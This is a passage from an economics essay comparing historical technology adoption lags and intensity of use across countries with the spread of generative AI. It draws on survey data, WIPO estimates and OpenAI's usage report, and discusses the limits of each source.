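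| Military regime | −0.33* | −0.35* | −0.31* |
| No executive with a formal post | −0.40* | −0.76* | −0.10 |
| Effective legislature | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.08* |
| Electricity output (log) | 0.15* | 0.18* | 0.12* |

Schooling has a clear effect only after 1945. This weakens the claim that skills have always set the pace, though poor data on early enrolment could be hiding an earlier effect. The type of executive mattered mainly before 1945, because almost all of these countries were parliamentary democracies afterwards. Openness has no clear effect here, but Comin and Hobijn report that it did matter for technologies with predecessors, and more so after the war. They did not include the predecessor technology itself in this comparison.

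They suggest that countries caught up faster after 1945 because their schooling, openness and government had become more alike. This is plausible, but they call it a conjecture and do not test it in the regression.

### Which study found what

Some later papers mistakenly credit these findings to Comin and Hobijn's 2010 study of adoption lags. In the 2008 draft of that study, Comin and Hobijn say that explaining what causes the lags is beyond its goals. The regression on schooling, trade and politics comes from the 2004 study and concerns intensity of use.

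The confusion may come from a 2006 working paper with the same title as the 2010 study, in which Comin and Hobijn did relate adoption lags to schooling and trade. It covers 19 technologies in 21 industrial countries between 1870 and 1998. More schooling went with shorter lags for PCs, industrial robots, aircraft and electricity, and openness to trade went with shorter lags mainly in transport. They found no important effect for telecommunications, steel or textiles. This is some direct evidence that skills affect when countries adopt a technology, but only for certain technologies.

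### Computers and schooling

The 23 industrial economies leave out most of the world. Caselli and Coleman (2001), in *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion*, used a much wider sample to study computers, the earlier technology of most interest for AI. Few countries had figures on computer investment, so they used imports of computer equipment per worker between 1970 and 1990, reasoning that most countries made no computers of their own. In 1990, Sweden imported $290 worth per worker and Kenya imported 95 cents' worth.

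In their main sample of 89 countries, those where the share of workers educated beyond primary school was one percentage point higher invested about 1% more in computers per worker, at the same income. A country that imported 10% more manufactures other than computers per worker from OECD members invested about 6% more in computers, perhaps because trade spreads knowledge of how to use them. The share of people who spoke English made no difference once they allowed for the other variables. Sub-Saharan African countries often had more computers than their schooling, trade and investment would predict, so the region does not seem to have had a further handicap.

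Imports are a poor measure of computer adoption in countries that make computers themselves, so Caselli and Coleman repeated the analysis for countries that exported no computers, and again with production figures for the countries that had them. Schooling and manufactured imports from the OECD mattered in both analyses.

Schooling could matter because educated workers are better at adopting anything new, as Nelson and Phelps thought, or because computers are more useful to educated workers. The advantage should fade as computers become familiar if the first explanation is right, and last if the second is. Caselli and Coleman could not tell which was true. In their separate regressions for each year, the effect of one percentage point of schooling was between 1.1% and 1.5% up to 1985 but only 0.1% in 1990. The advantage may have been fading, but the yearly estimates are too imprecise to rely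 on. If schooling helps mainly with adopting generative AI, less-schooled countries will be late but will catch up, whereas if it helps with using it, they could have the same software for decades and still get less from it.

A more recent paper, Asif and Lahiri's *Dimensions of Human Capital and Technological Diffusion* (2021), found a weaker link between skills and adoption. It criticised pooling many technologies in one regression, as Comin and Hobijn had done. It instead examined 21 technologies one at a time, with data from 1964 to 2003, and measured skills by scores on international school tests. Higher mathematics scores were associated with more intensive use of only 10 of the 21 technologies, and with shorter usage lags for only three. Higher science scores were associated with more intensive use of five and shorter lags for four.

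In Asif and Lahiri's study, a country's past use of a technology was by far the best predictor of its present use. They take this as evidence of learning by doing, which would fit absorptive capacity well, since Cohen and Levinthal stressed practice over brief exposure. But past use would predict present use under almost any theory. A country with high incomes or a good power grid will have many computers year after year, whether or not people learn from using them. Including past use as a predictor also hides whatever schooling did to raise that past use.

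### Engineers and inventors

Average schooling is a poor guide to which skills a country needs. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies require a broad base of ordinary engineers. In an interview with The Wire China about his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he says that political leaders pay too much attention to who invents a technology and too little to who spreads it through the economy.

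Ding bases this on three industrial revolutions. Britain became the leading economy between 1760 and 1840 by spreading the use of cheap iron, which made early mechanisation possible. The United States overtook it between 1870 and 1914, although it was far from the scientific frontier and behind Britain and Germany in chemistry. The American advantage was in machine tools that cut parts precisely enough to be interchangeable, and in using those tools widely, to make products from sewing machines to bicycles.

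Japan is Ding's example of a country that innovated but did not take the lead. In the late twentieth century it dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But Japanese businesses computerised much more slowly than American ones, which Ding attributes to a shortage of software engineers. This is compatible with Comin and Hobijn's estimate that PCs reached Japan only three years after they reached the United States, because Ding is describing how widely firms used computers, not when computers first arrived.

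Ding expects the same distinction to matter for AI, and thinks it favours the United States over China. China ranked around the top ten in the world on measures of the capacity to innovate, such as the reputation of a country's top three universities, but its average rank was closer to the forties on measures of the capacity to spread technology, such as links between universities and industry. Ding also counted 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference.

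The university count is an odd measure of what he has in mind. His example of the kind of person who matters is Yuan Wenkai, a graduate of an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong who became an expert in running automated warehouses. People like Yuan do not publish at AI conferences, so China could have many of them and still score poorly on this measure.

The historical argument is stronger, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of training from other causes. Ding acknowledges that income, competition and common technical standards also affect how fast a technology spreads. Japan is the most useful case because it was already rich, so if a shortage of software engineers held it back, high income alone was not enough for fast adoption.

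### Selection, income and old habits

All 23 economies in Comin and Hobijn's main study became rich. Comin and Hobijn chose them because they had the best data. But if a sample includes only countries that succeeded, those that started out poorer will always seem to catch up, because the ones that failed to are missing. The economist Bradford DeLong pointed out this problem in 1988 in a debate about economic growth, and Comin and Hobijn acknowledge it. It most weakens the claim that laggards caught up faster after 1945.

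It is harder to say how the selection affects the results for schooling. Leaving out countries that built schools and stayed poor would make schooling look too important. But leaving out countries with hardly any schools could make it look less important than it is, because a little more education might have made the most difference there. Studies by Benhabib and Spiegel and by Caselli and Coleman included many poor countries and still found that schooling mattered, so the result does not depend on sampling only successful countries.

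The more serious difficulty is that rich countries can afford both schools and machines, so countries with more schooling would tend to have more machines even if schooling did nothing for adoption. Nelson and Phelps already noted that some of their farmers were probably both educated and quick to adopt new methods because they came from prosperous families.

Comin and Hobijn were too confident in arguing that, because they allowed for income per person, the remaining correlation between schooling and technology use is hard to attribute to an omitted cause. Countries with the same income can still differ in how well their governments work, how equal they are or how many of their people live in cities, and any of these could affect both schooling and technology use. Income per person alone accounted for 23.7% of the differences in use, and adding school enrolment raised this only to 24.3%,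 in a slightly smaller sample. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of schooling, because education also raises income and the regression attributes that part of its effect to income.

A stricter test is whether a country's use of a technology rises when its own schooling rises. This controls for every lasting difference between countries, measured or not. When Caselli and Coleman ran this test, almost none of their variables remained significant. Comin and Hobijn's regression compares countries with one another and does not include such a test.

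The failure is not strong evidence against an effect of schooling, because schooling changes slowly and Caselli and Coleman had at most five observations per country. But it means most of the statistical case comes from comparing well-schooled countries with badly schooled ones, which differ in many other ways. Natural experiments, where schooling or access changed for reasons unrelated to a country's wealth, are better evidence of cause and effect.

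Experience with an old technology can also slow the switch to a new one. Countries that had made much of their steel by an older process were slower to adopt its successor. Comin and Hobijn doubt that skills were the reason, because the processes require fairly similar ones. The cost of abandoning working furnaces is a likelier explanation. Skills probably did slow the switch in cotton spinning, where Britain's mule spinners kept improving with practice. The difference between British and American spinning lasted until after the First World War.

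Comin and Hobijn found that, outside steel, latecomers rarely overtook the heaviest users of one technology when the next arrived. They conclude that some know-how is tied to a particular technology, which explains why old methods persist for so long, but that enough know-how carries over to the next technology to keep the leaders ahead.

How much carries over from computers to generative AI therefore matters for this view. Orderly digital records and staff who are used to software should help almost any firm that adopts it. Old computer systems that are costly to replace, and jobs built around them, could hold firms back.

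## The case that generative AI escapes the old lags

People who expect generative AI to spread without the old delays argue mainly that it runs on existing computers and networks. Railways, telephones and electric motors could spread only as fast as countries built tracks, wires and power stations. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) names electricity, connectivity and computing as the foundations of AI, and billions of people already have all three, so they can use a chatbot as they would any other website.

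Generative AI is also cheap to try. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) point out in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that PC users had to buy expensive hardware, and internet users needed a modem and a contract with a provider. ChatGPT has a free version and takes no technical expertise to use. Only about 5% of its users paid for it in April 2025, according to *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. Users also get improvements without new equipment. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of models from the American company Anthropic moved to each new version within two months.

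History seems to support the argument too. Adoption lags had been shrinking for two centuries before ChatGPT appeared, so a very short lag for AI would continue that trend.

### The first years compared with PCs and the internet

The best evidence on speed comes from the United States. In 1984 the Census Bureau began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. Bick and colleagues replaced "a computer" with "Generative AI" in that question and have put it to a large online sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter since August 2024. They count each technology's age from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

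In early estimates from the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), about 40% of adults used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took about five years to reach that level, and the PC about 12. AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where adoption was 34% for AI after two years and 5% for PCs after three. At work, adoption was almost the same, at 27% for AI and 25% for PCs.

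AI has since pulled ahead at work as well. The table gives the current estimates from two data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

| Quarter | Workers who use it for their job (%) | Adults who use it for any purpose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 33.3 | 44.6 |
| Q4 2024 | 31.0 | 46.3 |
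| Q1 2025 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1 | 51.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7 | 55.9 |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2 | 61.8 |

At the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job. The PC had reached 25% of workers at the same age. The difference was larger among all adults, with 56% for generative AI and 20% for the PC.

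One often-quoted pair of figures exaggerates the recent rise. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), for example, says that the share of American workers using generative AI rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. Both figures come from Bick and colleagues, who have since revised their 2024 figures upward. The current series averages 32% for the second half of 2024, so the increase is 11 percentage points instead of 17. With the higher figures, the 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* says workers adopted generative AI faster than the PC, while earlier drafts said they adopted it about as fast.

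The revision makes the 2024 level less certain. Bick and colleagues had checked their original estimate against a second online survey, which found that 27% of workers used generative AI in December 2024, close to the old figure but several points below the new one. The upward trend is more certain, because other polls also show it. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that the pollster Gallup found the share of workers using AI rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in February 2026, and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) gives 52% for the second quarter. Gallup's level is higher partly because it counts people who use AI only a few times a year.

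Although AI has spread faster than PCs did, it has spread among much the same kinds of workers. In 2024 about 40% of workers with a university degree used generative AI, twice the share of those without one, and the figures for PCs in 1984 were nearly identical. Younger and better-paid workers also used each technology more. The main difference is that women used PCs more than men did, because many of them were secretaries, whereas men use AI more. Education makes about as much difference as it did forty years ago, which suggests that absorptive capacity still matters.

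### Microsoft's claim and the global count

Microsoft calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history. It bases this on a count of everyone who has ever used an AI tool, which passed 1.2 billion people in less than three years. Microsoft says the internet, the PC and the smartphone all spread more slowly.

Such a count favours newer technologies because the world's population has grown by over 80% since IBM launched its PC, so the same share of people is now a much larger number. The 1.2 billion users are about 15% of the world's population. Estimates for a single product can also differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT had 110 million users in early 2024, while Henseke cites a study, based largely on web traffic, that puts the figure at 500 million.

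Microsoft sells AI services, so it has an interest in the claim. CCIA's *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), from a trade association of technology companies, also calls generative AI the most rapidly adopted general-purpose technology in history, citing its use by three in five American adults within three years. That share is close to what Bick and colleagues found, and their surveys support the claim that generative AI spread faster than PCs and the internet, at least in the United States. Nobody counted the early users of most older technologies, so the data can't show that its adoption was the fastest "in human history".

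The speed may also be due more to the internet than to AI. ChatGPT reportedly gained 100 million users in about two months. Epoch AI found only two products that may have grown faster, the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads, and neither is a general-purpose technology. Anything free that runs on a phone can now reach an enormous number of people within weeks, whether or not it changes how they work.

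### Extending the historical trend

In the estimates by Comin and Hobijn, lags shrink by 4.3 years per decade and reach 8 years for the internet, which they date from its basic communication protocol of 1983. ChatGPT came 39 years after that protocol. If the trend had continued, the average lag for generative AI would be

8 − (39 × 0.43) = 8 − 17 = −9 years

Taken literally, this means that the average country adopted generative AI in 2013, nine years before its invention.

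Extending the downward trend in lags as a straight line is a mistake, because the line eventually predicts lags below zero, which are impossible. This one does so for technologies invented around 2002. It was already wrong before ChatGPT. It gives a lag of under six months for 3G mobile networks, launched in 2001, whereas WIPO estimates seven years. Comin and Hobijn themselves wrote in 2008 that the trend "cannot go on forever".

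The estimate is very different if lags are assumed to shrink by a constant percentage each year, so that they never reach zero. A curve of this kind drawn from the steamship's 118 years to the internet's 8 halves the lag about every 50 years, and it gives a lag of about five years for a technology invented in 2022. Whether the estimate is −9 or 5 years depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which the past data can't settle. The trend is a good reason to expect AI to arrive sooner than older technologies did, but it doesn't give a usable number. Even a correct estimate would cover only when AI arrives, not how intensively people use it.

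Epoch AI extended a different trend, in how long consumer technologies such as electricity and microwave ovens took to spread among American households. The time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If that trend continued to 2022, a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly after just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

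This comparison is more useful because the trend at least gives answers that are possible, and AI clearly outpaced it. But it compares individuals with households, and a household with one telephone counts as a user even if only one person makes calls. Epoch AI also had to estimate the number of American users from their share of visits to ChatGPT's website. The estimate of AI's lead is therefore rough, but the lead is too large to be explained by these problems alone.

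### Choosing a starting date

All of these comparisons depend on when one starts counting. In the spring of 2026, generative AI was three and a half years old counting from ChatGPT. It was about six counting from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and about nine counting from the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers published in 2017. Counting all language models as one technology could add decades.

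Sceptics can fairly object when a comparison dates AI from a popular product and older technologies from a laboratory invention. Comin and Hobijn, for example, date the PC from the first computer built around a microprocessor, in 1973. By that standard, 2017 is a better date for AI than 2022. But they are not entirely consistent, because they date electricity from the first commercial power station and railways from the first regular service, which are more like the launch of ChatGPT.

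The dates Bick and colleagues use, which they chose partly by asking ChatGPT, are also open to argument. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, had gone on sale in 1977. Counting from that year would make PC adoption look slower and AI adoption faster by comparison.

The table shows how long each technology took to reach about 60% of American adults or a little more, counting first from its invention and then from its first mass-market product. The adoption figures come from Bick and colleagues, and the invention dates for the internet and PCs from Comin and Hobijn.

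| Technology | Share of adults | Years since invention | Years since first mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 62% in 2026 | 9 (from 2017) | 3.5 (from 2022) |
| Internet | 60% in 2002 | 19 (from 1983) | 7 (from 1995) |
| PC | 66% in 2001 | 28 (from 1973) | 20 (from 1981) |

Generative AI has spread about twice as fast as the internet on both measures, so the result holds with either kind of date, as long as the same kind is used for each technology.

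The choice of starting date matters more for the adoption lag. If ChatGPT reached virtually every country within days, as WIPO reports, the lag is close to zero when counted from 2022, about two years from 2020 and about five from 2017. All three are far below the historical average of more than 40 years.

### Trying a chatbot and buying a machine

Bick and colleagues accept that similar adoption rates for PCs and generative AI do not imply similar benefits. An office worker with a PC in 1984 usually had an employer who had paid for an expensive machine and expected it to be useful, while someone who uses a chatbot at work may have typed in a few questions for free.

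AI use looks less impressive under stricter measures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three surveys from late 2025. About 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. About 18% of firms used AI of any kind. Firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce, because large firms are the most likely to use it. The 78% is an upper limit on the share of workers who might have AI tools at work and is a poor guide to how many use them.

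The gap at work is probably narrower than 41% against 25%, because a computer on a desk is more likely to be part of someone's regular work than a website they have visited. Counting only daily users of AI would put it well behind where the PC was after three years. That would be unfair to AI, though, since the 1984 question did not ask how often people used their computers, and some surely used them rarely.

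AI use is also spread thinly across tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them.

One argument that generative AI will escape the old lags is that its use is deepening. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week rose from 28% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39% in the second quarter of 2026, and the share of all working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. The St. Louis Fed economists also found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and they expect use to deepen as others gain experience. This is plausible, but experience may not be the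 cause, since the people with the most uses for AI may have taken it up first.

Another reply is that generative AI requires no new machine, so it can skip the years that firms once spent waiting until they could afford one. This is right about first use. But Henseke notes that, however easy the tool looks, workers have to learn to write effective prompts, judge the output and fit the tool into their routines. This learning resembles the complementary investments that slowed earlier technologies, and it is still needed when the chatbot is free.

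### Countries that are blocked or unconnected

Epoch AI notes that leading developers allow the use of some models only in certain countries. OpenAI, for example, did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia at launch. Governments can also block services. Counting a country as reached once it has its first user can miss these restrictions, because a few people usually find a way around them.

A restriction on one product does not necessarily keep the technology out of a country. Microsoft estimated in 2025 that China's best models were less than six months behind the American ones, so Chinese users had good alternatives. Most countries could not turn to a leading model of their own, because only seven had developed any of the top 200. The others can still use open-weight models, which anyone may download, but running a good one for many people takes expensive computers.

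Lack of an internet connection is a more serious obstacle, and American surveys provide almost no evidence about it because about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access in 2022. Microsoft reports that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the basics needed to use AI. The 1.2 billion AI users it counts would then be almost 30% of the people who have those basics. That is very fast adoption, but it is no evidence of how AI will spread among the other half. Even where nearly everyone is connected, other countries may not match the American pace. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in AI adoption between the United States and Europe and among European countries.

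For the most part, people without the internet are waiting for a connection, and will get generative AI as soon as they have one. Its spread is therefore subject to the lags of electricity and the internet wherever people still lack them.

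## The case that technology arrives everywhere but is used unequally

A country can have a technology for decades and still make little use of it. Some economists expect generative AI to reach almost every country quickly, but expect rich countries to keep using it much more. The main historical evidence comes from Comin and Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the cotton-spinning machines of 1779 to the internet. They found that, over time, new technologies began reaching poor countries almost as early as rich ones, but the gap in how much the two groups used them grew.

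### Telling late arrival from low use

A country with few telephones may have got them late, or got them early but never installed many. Comin and Mestieri distinguish these cases by extending the method Comin and Hobijn used to date arrivals. The method assumes that the adoption curve has the same shape in every country. Late arrival shifts the curve to the right, and low intensity of use shifts it down.

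Suppose two countries have the same income, and in each the ratio of telephones to GDP grows in proportion to the years since the telephone arrived. The figures below are invented.

| Year | Country A | Country B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 600 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 1980 | 800 | 200 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 1,000 | 300 | 3.3 |
| 2040 | 1,400 | 500 | 2.8 |

To tell why B has so few telephones, we need its growth as well as the 1960 figures. B's telephones doubled between 1960 and 1980, so the time since their arrival must have doubled too, from 20 years to 40, which means they arrived in 1940. A's telephones grew by a third, which fits an increase from 60 years to 80 and an arrival in 1900. By 1960, A had added an average of 10 telephones for each year since arrival (600 / 60) and B had added 5 (100 / 20), so B's intensity of use is half of A's.

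B's 40-year delay matters less as time passes, and the ratio falls from 6 towards 2. It never drops below 2, because B still uses the telephone half as intensively.

The actual equation also allows for the other influences in Comin and Hobijn's equation, and for changes in each decade that were common to Western countries or to non-Western ones. Comin and Mestieri measure each country's intensity relative to the average of 17 countries they class as Western, including Japan. Their measure is closer to productivity than to a count of machines. In their model, 1% lower intensity means about 4.6% less output from the technology, so a country with half the Western intensity could have far fewer than half as many telephones.

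The method depends on the curves having the same shape across countries. When Comin and Mestieri let the curvature differ between countries, in 94% of cases they could not reject a common shape. This is only moderately reassuring, since noisy data would also make real differences hard to detect.

### How the two gaps changed

Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 arrived in Western countries after about 37 years and in other countries after about 79. For a technology invented in 1983, the date they use for the internet, the lags are 11 and 14 years. The gap between the two groups shrank from over 40 years to about three.

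The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. For a technology invented in 1820, intensity of use in non-Western countries was about 55% of the Western level. That figure falls by 0.5% for each later year of invention, reaching 24% on the trend line for a technology invented in 1983.

The table shows average intensity for some of the technologies, with estimates that WIPO made in 2026 using the same method. Intensity in the leading economies is set at 100%, and the averages include those economies.

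| Technology | Invention date | Comin and Mestieri (%) | WIPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 75 | 62 |
| Railways, freight | 1825 | 72 | 74 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 34 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 48 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 27 | 24 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 30 | 57 |
| Harvesters | 1912 | 24 | 22 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | 81 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 48 | 43 |
| PCs | 1973 | 55 | 50 |
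| Electric cars | 1973 | – | 76 |
| Wind power | 1978 | – | 99 |
| Internet | 1983 | 47 | 44 |
| 2G networks | 1991 | – | 110 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | – | 98 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | – | 135 |

The steady decline describes these figures poorly. The gap is much wider for telephones and cars than for ships and railways, but narrower again for PCs and the internet. Invention dates explain only 11% of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries. Comin and Mestieri also tried a single sudden break instead of a steady trend, and it fitted worse. Still, the evidence that a large gap opened with the inventions of the late nineteenth century is stronger than the evidence that it has kept growing since. If it has stopped growing, the record gives reason to expect that AI will be used very unequally, but not that it will be used more unequally than PCs.

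### What unequal use did to incomes

In 1820, average income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world. By 2000 the ratio had grown to 7.2, an increase by a factor of about 3.9. To find out how much of this increase technology could explain, Comin and Mestieri simulated the two groups of countries from the start of the Industrial Revolution. In the simulation, the best available technology improves enough to raise income by 0.2% a year until 1765 and by 2% a year afterwards. The groups differ only in how late they adopt each technology and how intensively they use it, both of which follow the estimated trends.

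The simulated income ratio grows by a factor of 2.95, about three quarters of the actual increase. Comin and Mestieri's 2013 draft gave 80%.

Adoption lags mattered most in the nineteenth century. In the simulation, growth starts to accelerate around 1830 in Western countries and around 1870 elsewhere. By 1900 the ratio of Western to non-Western income has grown by 32%, or by 16% if the gap in how intensively countries use technology stays at its pre-industrial level. Late arrival therefore accounts for half of the century's divergence, and the widening gap in intensity of use accounts for the other half.

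In the twentieth century, the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries narrowed, which helped poor countries catch up, but the gap in intensity of use widened and more than offset this. If the intensity gap had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. If adoption lags had stayed at their early level instead, the ratio would have grown 3.5-fold.

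These results depend on the 25 technologies being typical of those invented since 1765, and on the steady decline in intensity, which fits the data only loosely. The simulation also takes the differences in use as given and does not explain them. Comin and Mestieri looked for a cause but did not find one. Recent technologies do not need more capital than early ones, and the quality of institutions has become more similar across countries. Differences in absorptive capacity could be the reason, but the study does not test this.

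### Is the gap in use closing?

According to WIPO's abstract, developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, compared with 47% in Comin and Mestieri's study. Both figures understate the gap because they include the leading economies, which average 100% by definition. Without those economies, the averages calculated from the published numbers are about 43% in WIPO's data and 36% in Comin and Mestieri's. A separate regression in WIPO's paper gives 44%.

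WIPO also reports that the gap has begun to close for the newest technologies. Intensity of use in developing economies falls by 0.29% for each later year of invention among technologies invented before 1990, but rises by 1.2% for each later year among those invented after 1990. WIPO's flagship report presents this reversal as established, stating that the gap "was first widening, now it is narrowing".

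The evidence for this is thin. The only technologies after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, so the upward trend is based on only three invention dates. The trend explains about 5% of the variation in 83 estimates for developing economies. Intensity is also lower for 3G than for the older 2G, and WIPO had to discard more than half of its estimates for these networks.

The larger problem is that WIPO's figures for these networks measure signal coverage, not use. Once a signal reaches nearly everyone, the coverage gap has to disappear, whatever people do with their phones. WIPO's figure for mobile phones themselves is 43%. It comes from older data, and phone ownership has spread since, but the contrast is too large to treat coverage as a measure of use.

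Wind and solar power are better evidence that the gap can close, because WIPO measures them by the electricity they generate. Average intensity is 99% for wind and 81% for solar, far above the figures for most older technologies. But the estimates cover only 32 countries for wind and 35 for solar. A wind farm also needs only a few specialists and a grid connection, whereas using AI well takes some skill from each person who works with it. The internet is a closer comparison to AI, and its average intensity is 44%.

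### Skills and the escape from low productivity

If countries differ in how well they use technology, the differences should show up in productivity. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund working paper published in September, Imam and Temple (2026) estimated how long countries remain in the lowest of four productivity groups. The expected time was 65 years for countries below a certain level of human capital, measured mainly by schooling, and 25 years for those above it.

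Nobody observed a 65-year wait, since the data run only from 1960 to 2015. Imam and Temple inferred it from shorter movements. They measured each country's total factor productivity relative to the United States every five years and sorted countries into groups with fixed boundaries. The lowest group is everything below 65% of the American level. Then they counted how often countries changed groups. Of those that began a five-year period in the lowest group, 88.6% were still there at the end. If 11.4% leave every five years, the expected time to leave is

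5 / 0.114 = 44 years

They next searched for the level of human capital that best divided the countries into two sets with different chances of leaving the lowest group. Below that level, about 7.7% left every five years, which implies an average wait of 65 years (5 / 0.077). Above it, about 19.7% left, which implies an average of 25 years. Individual waits would vary widely. With a 7.7% chance every five years, half of the countries would leave within about 43 years, while some would remain for more than a century.

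The calculation assumes that a country's chance of leaving depends only on its current group. It therefore gives a country that has just fallen into the lowest group the same chance as one that has been there for 50 years, and a country at 64% of the American level the same chance as one at 20%. It also assumes the chances never change. When Imam and Temple counted movements over ten years instead of five, the expected time for all countries fell from 44 years to 30, so these assumptions don't hold exactly.

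The threshold is very uncertain. The best estimate is 68% of the American human-capital index, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 84%. Imam and Temple also split the countries at the median for each year, which avoids searching for a threshold, and got 79 and 28 years. The contrast between more and less skilled countries is therefore more reliable than any particular cutoff.

Even the contrast may not be due to skills. Countries with more schooling tend to be richer and closer to the boundary of the next group. When Imam and Temple allowed for a country's exact starting productivity and income, the link between human capital and leaving the lowest group almost disappeared. They say they have not found a causal threshold. Human capital's link with productivity growth held up better. Among countries with similar starting productivity, income and capital, one whose human capital was 10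 percentage points higher relative to the United States gained about 2% more in relative productivity over five years.

Their comparison of machines, schooling and productivity bears more directly on unequal use. In the same sample, the expected time to leave the lowest group was 16 years for capital, 32 for human capital and 44 for productivity. Countries acquired equipment and schooling faster than they learned to produce more with them. The arrival of PCs and the internet did not clearly help. The expected time for productivity was 38 years before 1995 and 56 years afterwards, though the difference could be due to chance. Measured productivity also reflects management, institutions and measurement error, so it is only an indirect sign of how well a country uses technology.

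Imam and Temple expect the same problem with AI, and call the unequal ability to turn it into productivity the "Intelligence Divide". In one of their scenarios, AI makes it easier for countries at every level to move up, and the expected time in the lowest group falls from 44 years to 29. In the other, AI helps mainly countries that are already capable, and the time rises to 59 years. They chose the size of these effects, so the scenarios illustrate what is at stake without showing which outcome is more likely.

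### How deeply people use ChatGPT

The most detailed figures on how deeply people use AI come from OpenAI, which sells it. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) compares more than 70 countries that have many ChatGPT users. It reports that people in the leading countries use three times as much of ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" as people in the lagging ones.

The phrase refers to reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working out an answer. Harder questions usually need more of them. According to OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026), each country's figure is the number used by its median monthly user of ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription. "Per person" therefore means per subscriber rather than per inhabitant.

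Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, which is not what the historical pattern would suggest. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang*, which announced the report, states that income alone does not explain the gap. But OpenAI acknowledges that $20 is a much larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay it there may be unusually keen users. Subscribers in Pakistan may therefore be a very poor guide to the wider population.

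A country's AI use per person depends on what share of people use it and how much each of them uses it. Suppose 1% of people subscribe in one country and 10% in another. Even if each subscriber in the first country uses AI three times as much, that country still uses less than a third as much per person. OpenAI's ranking is compatible with a large gap between rich and poor countries, but it does not show that one exists.

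Countries differ more in demanding uses than in simple ones. In Singapore, the leading country for coding, users send more than three times as many coding messages as users in a typical country. For looking up information and creating media, the leading countries are only 46% ahead. People in leading countries also use tools such as data analysis and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, two to four times as much as people in a typical country. This fits the idea that access spreads more evenly than advanced use. But Vietnam and Pakistan also rank near the top for using agents, so advanced use is not confined to rich countries.

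OpenAI has a commercial interest in describing low use as a problem. The report promotes OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes the fair criticism that more use would primarily benefit OpenAI. The article also objects that OpenAI treats heavy use of reasoning as a sign of productivity. OpenAI supports this with a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people with more suitable work may both use those features more and save more time. A student who uses ChatGPT to solve difficult puzzles would also score highly on reasoning tokens without producing anything.

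### Income and the mix of industries

Poor countries may use less of a technology because they are poor or because their people do other kinds of work. In that case, low intensity of use would not be evidence that they lack the ability to use it.

Comin and Mestieri's main estimates allow for income, but they assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to GDP. If people spend a growing share of their income on cars and telephones as they get richer, this assumption makes poor countries seem to use these technologies less than their incomes would explain. So Comin and Mestieri estimated the relationship between income and use from the long histories of the United States, Britain and France, where 1% more income went with 1.6% to 2% more use. With these figures, the gap in intensity widened by 0.44% a year rather than 0.50%, and the simulation still explained 67% of the divergence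 in incomes. Income alone is therefore unlikely to explain the widening, unless demand in today's poor countries responds to income very differently than it did in those three.

The measure of intensity is not adjusted for each country's mix of industries, and it includes everything particular to a country and a technology, such as bad roads for cars or a lack of credit to buy machines. But differences in the mix of industries can't explain the whole pattern. Poor countries have a larger share of their workers in farming, which should give them more use for farm machinery, yet the gap for harvesters is among the widest. Low wages are a likelier reason, since a farmer who can hire cheap labour has less to gain from a machine.

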